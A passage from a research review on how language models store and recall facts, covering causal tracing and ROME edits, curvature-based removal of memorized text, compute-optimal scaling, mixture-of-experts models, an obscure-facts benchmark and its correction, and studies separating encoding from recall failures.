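The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers look up a subject's properties as the model reads the end of the name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this flow of information by intervening on the attention between tokens.

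Meng and colleagues then tested the idea by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix in an MLP layer as an associative memory and adds a single outer product to it:

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the key for the Space Needle. The experimenters first find a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris", then choose Λ so that W_new k* = v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys the layer usually receives, and dividing by it limits how much the edit disturbs other facts. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

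In a reassessment, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that the success of such edits has made it seem plausible that MLP weights store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. On average, ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact explained only 0.1 percentage points more. Results were similar when they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them.

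Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so a large enough contribution toward "Paris" can outweigh "Seattle" even though the weights that produced "Seattle" are unchanged. A successful edit therefore shows only that changing that layer can control the answer. Tracing still shows where a fact's information appears during the computation.

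### An attempt to reverse-engineer recall

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain how MLP weights turn a name into a fact. They chose 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) the open language model Pythia 2.8B could recall. They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, which could identify the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. Then they tested two explanations.

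Under the first hypothesis, individual neurons detect combinations such as "Michael" and "Jordan", and each supplies everything the model knows about the person. If so, the five layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about Michael Jordan, but across nine such facts, the neurons that mattered for one mostly did not matter for another.

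The second explanation was that early layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, and later layers look up the code. If so, a simple classifier should be unable to read the sport from the early layers' output. But the classifier's accuracy started at about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers did partly scramble the names, so this explanation may be partly right.

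The team found one neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with an average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", and it accounted for only part of the lookup.

In a later post, the Google DeepMind team argued that pure memorization has no meaningful intermediate steps to find. The addition circuit in grokked transformers uses sines and cosines that are meaningful for every pair of numbers, but nothing about George Brett helps determine Tim Duncan's sport. The table of names and sports may be the only complete description of what the network computes. The team expected to find more structure in mixed cases such as English plurals, which have both a rule and exceptions.

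This argument limits how short a description of the facts can be, but the storage method could still have a short description. The individual weights in the clock example mean nothing, yet one line of mathematics produces them from the list of birthdays. Nobody has found an equally simple rule that produces Pythia's weights.

### Ordering weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorized material from general mechanisms without locating any particular fact. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance t in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½ct².

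Earlier studies had found that curvature is high around memorized examples, because a small change to certain weights can ruin an exact recitation. But when curvature is averaged over many examples, it is lower in the directions used for memorization than in those used for general skills. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, each with its own direction in the weights. Each direction has a curvature of 100 for its own passage and zero for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. A direction that serves a general skill and has a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1, which is ten times as high.

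Computing every curvature in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, it needs two averages over a sample of text, here about 20 million tokens. One, A, records how the matrix's inputs vary together, and the other, G, does the same for the gradients at its outputs, which measure how the loss responds to each output. The eigenvectors of A and G are the independent directions of this variation, and their eigenvalues measure its strength. If uᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G, and vⱼ and μⱼ are those of A, the weight matrix can be written as

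W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

and the component uᵢ vⱼᵀ has an average curvature of about λᵢμⱼ. This is again a sum of outer products, but the components come from the statistics of the text and do not each correspond to a fact.

The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues first tried it on an image network trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures, so they knew which labels it must have memorized. After the edit, the network gave the random label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned the general pattern for many of the mislabeled pictures, but the memorized labels had been overriding it.

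They then edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. They tested it on passages that the original model could recite, giving it 64 tokens and asking for the next 48. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

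Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual parameters to switch off. Balanced Subnet reduced exact recitation to 6.0% for the passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations. Both edits made the model somewhat worse at ordinary text. The curvature edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, from 19.0 to 22.8, or about a quarter of a bit per token.

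### Arithmetic falls with the facts

The table gives scores in per cent for the original model and the two edits.

| Test | What it requires | Original | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA | Facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with an article | Facts from a supplied text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| OpenBookQA with the key fact | Use of a supplied fact | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
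| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | Logic | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Formal fallacies | Logic | 54.0 | 52.0 | 45.2 |
| Word sorting | Alphabetical order | 13.6 | 13.6 | 0.4 |

The curvature edit damaged recall of facts from memory, but the model could still use facts given in its prompt. Recall fell most for rare kinds of facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits the averaging argument, because weights used for a frequently mentioned fact affect the loss on more of the text.

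The edit reduced arithmetic performance at least as much as factual recall, even though arithmetic follows rules. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, including the correct products 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Scores on most logic tests changed little. The small gains on some of them may be due to chance, and Merullo and colleagues' example of improved Boolean reasoning contains two mistakes that cancel out.

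They offer two explanations. The model may have memorized many sums as separate facts, in which case the edit removed them for the same reason that it removed rare facts. Or the model may calculate with a precise mechanism that little of the training text requires. Ranking weights by average curvature cannot distinguish these explanations, because it separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, and a rule can also be rarely used. In the earlier example, a rule needed for only one passage in 1,000, with a curvature of 100 on that passage, would also average 0.1.

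A third possibility, though unlikely to be the whole explanation, is that general damage to the model hurts calculation more than logic. One wrong digit spoils an answer, while a slightly damaged model can still choose the right option in a logic puzzle. Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet it lowered multistep arithmetic scores by only 2 points. Merullo and colleagues also found that arithmetic problems activated the low-curvature directions unusually strongly, as memorized text did.

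The explanations have different consequences for scale. Storing sums one by one takes more parameters as their number grows, as it does for birthdays, but a model with a compact, rarely used mechanism may already have enough parameters and need more training on arithmetic. Direct tests of how language models do arithmetic are better suited to deciding between these explanations.

### What removal can prove about storage

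If deleting some weights stops a model from giving an answer, the model needed those weights for that answer under those conditions, but they may not have stored the fact itself. The model also has to recognize the name, interpret the question and carry the result to the output, and damage to any of these steps can look like loss of the fact.

A model's failure to give an answer does not prove that the information is gone. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, their edited model correctly recited an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring memorized text back.

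Selective damage is better evidence of separate mechanisms, but it can also occur because one task is harder than the other. McClelland and Patterson raised this objection about the patient who had lost regular past tenses but kept most irregular ones. The objection is weaker if a second edit produces the opposite pattern, as the two edits to OLMo-2 nearly did. The curvature edit lowered the PopQA score by 21 points and did not lower the word sorting score, whereas Balanced Subnet lowered the PopQA score by 3 points and eliminated nearly all of the model's small word sorting score. However, Balanced Subnet sometimes made the model repeat the word "measure" many times, even after ordinary prompts, so the low sorting score may reflect broken output rather than a lost ability to sort.

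## Comparisons of models of different sizes

Edits to a model's weights have only partly separated facts from rules. Another approach is to compare models of different sizes and see which scores rise with the number of parameters. Researchers who train their own models can control the data and the amount of training computation, but they can usually afford to train only small ones. Released models cover a much wider range of sizes, but they differ in training data, design and how often they decline to answer.

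### The best size for a fixed training budget

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With a fixed amount of computation, more parameters therefore mean less training text. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a laboratory could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. The loss is lowest at some size in between, because a very small model can't make full use of so much text and a very large one is trained on too little.

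Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether this best size depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. For each budget and each of 19 datasets, they measured the models' loss on the correct answers, fitted a parabola to loss against model size, and took its lowest point as the best size. They compared this with the best size for predicting text in general, taken from a formula fitted to Meta's Llama 3 models.

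For factual questions, the best models were larger than the general optimum, especially at small compute budgets. For code, the best models were smaller and trained on more text. Roberts and colleagues call factual knowledge "capacity-hungry" and code "data-hungry". They first noticed the difference on about half of the datasets and then confirmed it on the rest.

With the same compute budget, a larger model is trained on fewer facts and on each one less often, which should increase coverage errors. Up to the best size for that budget, the extra parameters more than made up for this. The result is not evidence against adding data at a fixed number of parameters.

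The training data could have caused the difference, since about 58% of the text was rich in facts and only 20% was code. With so little code in the mixture, a model may need to be trained on more text to get enough of it. So Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, using the smallest budget. Raising either share increased the best model size for the corresponding skill. But when the two shares were equal, the best model for factual questions was still larger than the best model for code, and its size grew faster as the share rose. The two best sizes were equal only when the mixture contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

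Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts need more parameters because they are harder to compress. However, coding tests that covered many programming languages had larger optimal model sizes than tests limited to Python, which complicates the division between facts and code. Small models may not see enough of the rarer languages to learn their rules compactly, though the researchers could not check this on held-out datasets. If this explanation is right, a skill that follows rules can take up a lot of storage when it rarely appears in the training text. This might also be one reason Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic.

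Code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Roberts and colleagues chose it to avoid having to define reasoning, and they accept that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Programmers also have to remember the names of functions and libraries, many of which are arbitrary. Because the test measured loss on a reference answer, a model could score worse for assigning more probability to a different program that also worked.

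The researchers tested different data mixtures only at the smallest budget, because repeating the test at every budget would have required well over 1,000 more models. At the smallest budget, the best model size differed by more than 30% depending on whether they measured loss on web text or on code. At the three largest budgets, the difference was smaller but still above 10%.

### More parameters without more computation per token

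In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every added parameter provides both storage and computation on each token. A mixture-of-experts model separates the two. Each of its layers contains several MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters, but the number active for each token, and therefore the computation per token, stays almost the same.

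Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, first worked out what extra experts can do in a one-layer model. To memorize n random examples, the router can divide them among K experts, so that each expert stores only about n/K. If each input is a list of m numbers, the router itself needs K × m parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of active parameters is then

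n/K + K × m

With a million examples, m = 100 and 100 experts, this comes to 20,000 active parameters. A dense model would need about a million parameters, all of them active. The mixture-of-experts model also has about a million in total, so it saves computation but no storage.

Extra experts cannot help in the same way when the model must decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a network. The attention layer must combine information about both points' connections before any expert can work on it. If that layer is too narrow, it loses some of this information, and no number of experts can recover it. A dense model can solve the problem if it is wide enough. The proof applies only to models with one layer, which cannot make up for a narrow layer by working in several stages.

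Jelassi and colleagues found the same contrast in 12-layer models. They trained some models to memorize phone books with up to 3 million invented names and numbers, and others to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network. The largest phone book a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on the model's total parameter count. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters recalled more than a dense model with ten times as many. On new shortest-path problems, accuracy depended mainly on active parameters, and extra experts helped little.

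The researchers then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models answered world-knowledge questions about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, while using far less computation per token. They did worse than the dense models on commonsense and mathematics tests. Except at the smallest sizes, their accuracy also fell more than that of dense models when mathematics problems were new rather than from the training data, which suggests that they had partly memorized the training problems.

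In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that adding experts can make a model worse at reasoning if the amount of training text stays fixed. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. With the number of active experts held constant, adding more experts steadily improved factual recall on TriviaQA, but accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose at first and then fell. Loss, the usual measure of progress, kept falling on both training and held-out text even as GSM8K accuracy declined.

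Mathematical accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the parameters, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Models that used more experts for each token did better at mathematics at the same ratio. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that spreading a fixed amount of text over too many experts leaves each one with too little text to learn procedures well. A separate set of models, trained mostly on Python code and tested on programming problems, showed a similar pattern.

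Nakamura and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems. They also had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised accuracy overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. The researchers expect that more total parameters might also help reasoning if the models had more training text. The evidence therefore suggests that the models had too little data per parameter. It does not show that spare capacity itself harms the learning of rules.

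The two groups disagree about what some of their tests measure. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. Nakamura and colleagues treat it as a test of memorization, but Jelassi and colleagues group it with their commonsense reasoning tests. The phone-book and shortest-path tasks are better evidence because it is clear which of them a rule can solve.

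### A test of obscure facts

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* extends the comparison to released models. It contains 1,400 questions, divided equally among seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. Li took many of the questions from Wikidata. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work or another detail about them.

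The tiers are based on which of six "landmark" models of increasing size could answer each question. For example, a question went into the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters could answer it but one with 7.6 billion could not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, because these were often ambiguous.

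In the current version, a model's score is its percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line gives a score of about 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. It accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Allowing models to think before answering raised scores by only about 2 points on average.

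The straight line comes partly from how Li chose the questions. Almost every model does well on the first tier, so size hardly matters there. In the fourth tier, accuracy rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and in the seventh by only about 2. Because the landmarks are spread across the whole range of sizes, models of different sizes gain on different tiers, and the average rises steadily. A model ten times as large may therefore know much more than a gain of 16 points implies. The laboratory measurements of bits per parameter suggest that it could store about ten times as much.

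The fit also does not show that parameters alone cause the improvement, because larger released models may have trained on more or better text, and Li's method assumes that training was roughly similar across models. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence about the cause, but Li's test shows that the relation between size and factual recall extends to models hundreds of times larger.

Li also compared total and active parameters in 41 mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), who checked the work in the LessWrong post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, warn that this gap exaggerates the difference. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range limits how much variation active parameters can account for. In the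 version they examined, the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. They still agree with Li's conclusion, because a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters scored like a dense model of that size rather than one with 37 billion.

### Facts per parameter over time

Models of a given size have improved greatly on many tests. The "Densing Law" is an attempt to measure how fast. As Benjamin and Lawrence describe it, Xiao and colleagues proposed the law in 2024 after comparing 29 open models. They defined a model's "capability density" as

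density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

A model with 4 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues estimated that the highest density doubles about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a new model could match one from ten months earlier that had eight times as many parameters.

Because better training cannot shrink an arbitrary fact, Li expected the law to fail for obscure facts. To test this, Li fitted

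score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months since January 2024

to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The value of c shows how much scores rose each month among models of the same size. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, the figure Li used, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month, or 15 a year. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. The data are therefore consistent with no improvement at all. They also allow for an improvement of up to about 4 points a year, but not for anything close to 15.

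Li made the same calculation for four well-known tests, using the model developers' published scores. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro of exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions. The figure for Li's own test differs slightly from the one above because it comes from the 93 models in the size comparison.

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at fixed size |
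|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

Scores on the two tests of factual recall hardly changed for models of the same size, while scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year. This pattern would be expected if better training helps a model use its parameters for reasoning but does not let it store more facts in them. However, the SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, and developers may have trained on material similar to the best-known tests, which would exaggerate progress on them.

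Benjamin and Lawrence object to Li calling this result a "falsification" of the Densing Law, because the law was never meant to cover factual recall. They also doubt the law itself, partly because Xiao and colleagues measured density against a family of very small models of their own. Developers may have spent more training computation on small models, which would raise the models' density even without better methods. If so, the extra computation improved other abilities far more than it improved recall of obscure facts.

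### How scoring changed the size estimates

Li also used the fitted line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that circulated widely online. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis with Li's code and found two serious problems.

One was a scoring rule in the first version's code that raised any tier's negative score to zero, although the paper stated that tier scores could be negative. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. A small model that got 10 questions in a tier right and 190 wrong, for example, should have scored −90% but received zero. Without this floor, models with fewer than a billion parameters averaged about −39% instead of 5%, while models with more than 500 billion fell only from 57% to 51%.

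The floor raised the scores of small models so much that the fitted line was too flat. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. Ten extra points implied 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor, but only 2.3 times as many without it. The error was largest for the highest-scoring closed models, because estimating their sizes meant extending the line beyond most of the open models.

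The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400, including about a quarter of the questions about researchers, whose names often belonged to more than one person. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. They could not check every question by hand, so other faulty ones may remain.

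After Benjamin and Lawrence removed the floor and the flagged questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, fell from 3.1 trillion to 0.68 trillion, which is closer to the true size but still well off. They take the large change in the GPT-5.5 estimate as evidence that the estimates depend too much on scoring choices, and do not claim that 1.5 trillion is the right figure.

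Li accepted the criticism in a reply under the post and explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days. Li also listed other combinations of scoring rules and models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 of between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that it would not be honest to give a single figure.

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can no longer be negative and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and now gives a range for each closed model. The central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Without a penalty, a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that answers wrongly, so the estimates for cautious models may be too low. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 has a lower estimate than Claude Opus 4.5, which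 Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

The flat trend over time was much more robust than the size estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the calculation with and without the floor, without the thinking versions of models, and without the open landmark models. They also allowed for differences between developers and model families. In every case, the monthly change at fixed size stayed within 0.4 points of zero, whereas a doubling every 3.3 months would have produced a monthly change of 1.2 points.

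Greater caution in newer models could in principle hide an increase in what they know. The two scoring systems give some evidence against this. The first version penalized wrong answers, so a model scored higher by declining a question than by getting it wrong. The revised version removed that advantage. If caution had been hiding a large gain in knowledge, the trend should have been better with the penalty than without it. The trend was −0.10 points a month with the penalty and +0.13 without it, and neither figure differs clearly from zero.

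## Tests of why released models get facts wrong

A model may give a wrong answer on a test like Li's because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but could not retrieve it. A larger model is an obvious remedy for the first problem but may not be needed for the second. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in released models, calling the first an encoding failure and the second a recall failure.

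### One fact asked in several ways

Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights or training data of most leading models, so Calderon and colleagues infer what a model has stored from its answers. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in the kind of passage that probably taught it the fact. One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

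| Test | The model's task | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Continue the article's opening, which breaks off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | Read the same opening, then name the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three musicians, without the article | Bobby Paterson |
| Reversed question | Name the band that Paterson formed with the three musicians | Love and Money |
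| Reversed multiple choice | Choose between Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue | Love and Money |

Each model answered every item eight times. It passed an item if more than half of its answers were right, leaving out any that were not clearly right or wrong. A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of the first two tests with thinking turned off. It knows the fact only if it passes four questions without the article: a direct question and a reversed one, each in two versions, one worded much like the article and one in everyday language. A recall failure is a fact that the model has encoded but does not know. The multiple-choice versions test recognition and do not affect whether a fact counts as encoded or known.

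Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on the benchmark's 2,150 facts, with and without thinking. A language model wrote the questions and graded the roughly 4.5 million answers. A second grader, based on a model from another company, agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of answers.

### What the models stored and what they could recall

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column. It leaves out the 1% or less of facts that a model had not encoded but could answer with thinking.

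| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85 | 13 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57 | 29 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35 | 33 | 7 | 24 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 32 | 9 | 36 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 62 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 11 | 15 | 72 | 74 |

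In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as model size increased from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Recall failures rose from 13% to 58% of the facts that the model did not know even with thinking. For GPT-5, recall failures made up 75% of such facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but are not necessarily better at accessing them.

The last column suggests that recall failures became more common in the larger Gemma models partly because those models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall. Of the facts each model had encoded, the smallest recalled 6% without thinking and the largest 47%. Larger models in this family were therefore better at both storing and recalling facts, but storage improved faster than recall.

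Recall can also improve when encoding hardly changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both encoded about 98% of the facts, but recall failures with thinking fell from 18% in the older model to 11% in the newer one. Google has not published the models' sizes, so this comparison cannot show whether extra parameters helped.

Recall was weakest for rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63% in the second. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 83% of its encoded facts and the reversed ones for 74%, a much smaller drop than Berglund and colleagues found in controlled training. Rewording the questions made no significant difference. This result differs from those of the experiments in which each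 fact appeared in only one wording, perhaps because many Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere in different words.

### Does the test measure storage?

A model might complete a passage by inference instead of recalling the fact. The passages average 116 words, and the one about Love and Money gives the band's home city, its founding year and three of its members. A model that knows the Glasgow music scene might work out the bassist from these clues. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that can't be guessed from the passage, and they turned thinking off. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding tests for only 14% of the facts, so a small model can seldom infer the answer from the passage. But a larger model has more related knowledge to infer from. Passages about events after a model's training would be a better control, because the model could complete them only by inference.

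The definitions also make encoding easier to demonstrate than recall, since encoding requires one success in two tests and knowledge requires four in four. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would encode 96% of the facts but know only 41%, even though the tests were equally hard. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, which makes this effect smaller.

GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for 35% of its encoded facts, but failed a direct question for only 17%, so about half of the gap between encoding and recall comes from adding the reversed questions. Setting a higher pass mark did not remove the gap. When virtually every graded answer had to be right, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of their errors.

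Failures on reversed questions are less clearly failures of recall. The answer in both encoding tests is Paterson's name, so neither test shows that the model has stored a link from Paterson to the band. If the model must store each direction separately, as Lu and colleagues' results suggest, that link may be missing.

Calderon and colleagues reply that models recognize the answers to reversed questions. On multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. But a right choice does not prove that the reverse link exists. A model given the four bands can use the link it already has, by checking which band had Paterson as its bassist. It can also rule out Friends Again, which the question mentions.

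*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) raises a similar doubt about different kinds of question. The study switched off parts of a model and found evidence that models store the same fact separately for different tasks. If so, some recall failures may occur because the model lacks a copy of the fact for that task, just as Wang and colleagues' grokked transformers needed a second copy for composition. More training or more parameters might then help with these failures too.

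### Supplying the start of the answer

Another test uses no long passages. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the right answer and let them continue. When the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

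The first token also gives away information about the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about cities. For each question, they gave four of the models both the right start and the start of the other question's answer, using only cases where the model had considered the two starts about equally likely. The models continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This modest preference is evidence that the models had stored something about the answer.

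The models could rarely use this knowledge unaided. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B generated an answer from each of 36 possible first characters, and the answer with the highest confidence was kept. This helped little, because the original wrong start usually still scored highest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them, 40–50% in all but the three weakest models.

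Training can also weaken recall without changing the number of parameters. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialized subject, a model's score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. Those tests covered different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison alone does not show that the model could still recognize the answers it had stopped giving.

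### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Computation at answer time helped models recall arbitrary facts they had stored, although counting bits had suggested it should not. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that Calderon and colleagues' direct tests had missed, but only about 5–20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

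With thinking, models trained for it gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts. More varied guesses alone would not explain this, because they might include the right answer more often but would not make a model reliably correct. The Gemma models, which Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. Training may therefore matter as well as the extra tokens, though the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

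Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps models recall facts, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They found no sign that thinking helped more with questions that need several steps than with simple ones. Two other effects explained much of the gain.

The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set, EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the model was using the additional tokens even though they contained no information. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with the length of the filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

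The second effect comes from recalling related facts. The model misnamed the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got the name right when it could think and listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. The model again answered correctly, but failed when filler of the same length replaced the facts. Across many questions, adding such facts to the prompt produced most of the improvement that thinking did. The Wikipedia passages in Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests may help recall in a similar way.

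False statements in a model's thinking can make its final answer less likely to be right. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of answers were right when every fact the model had written in its thinking was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more mistakes in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when different attempts at the same question were compared.

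None of this contradicts Wang and colleagues' bound, which gives the lowest error possible with a given amount of memory. A model that fails to recall facts it has stored has an error above that minimum.

### Obscure facts may still be missing

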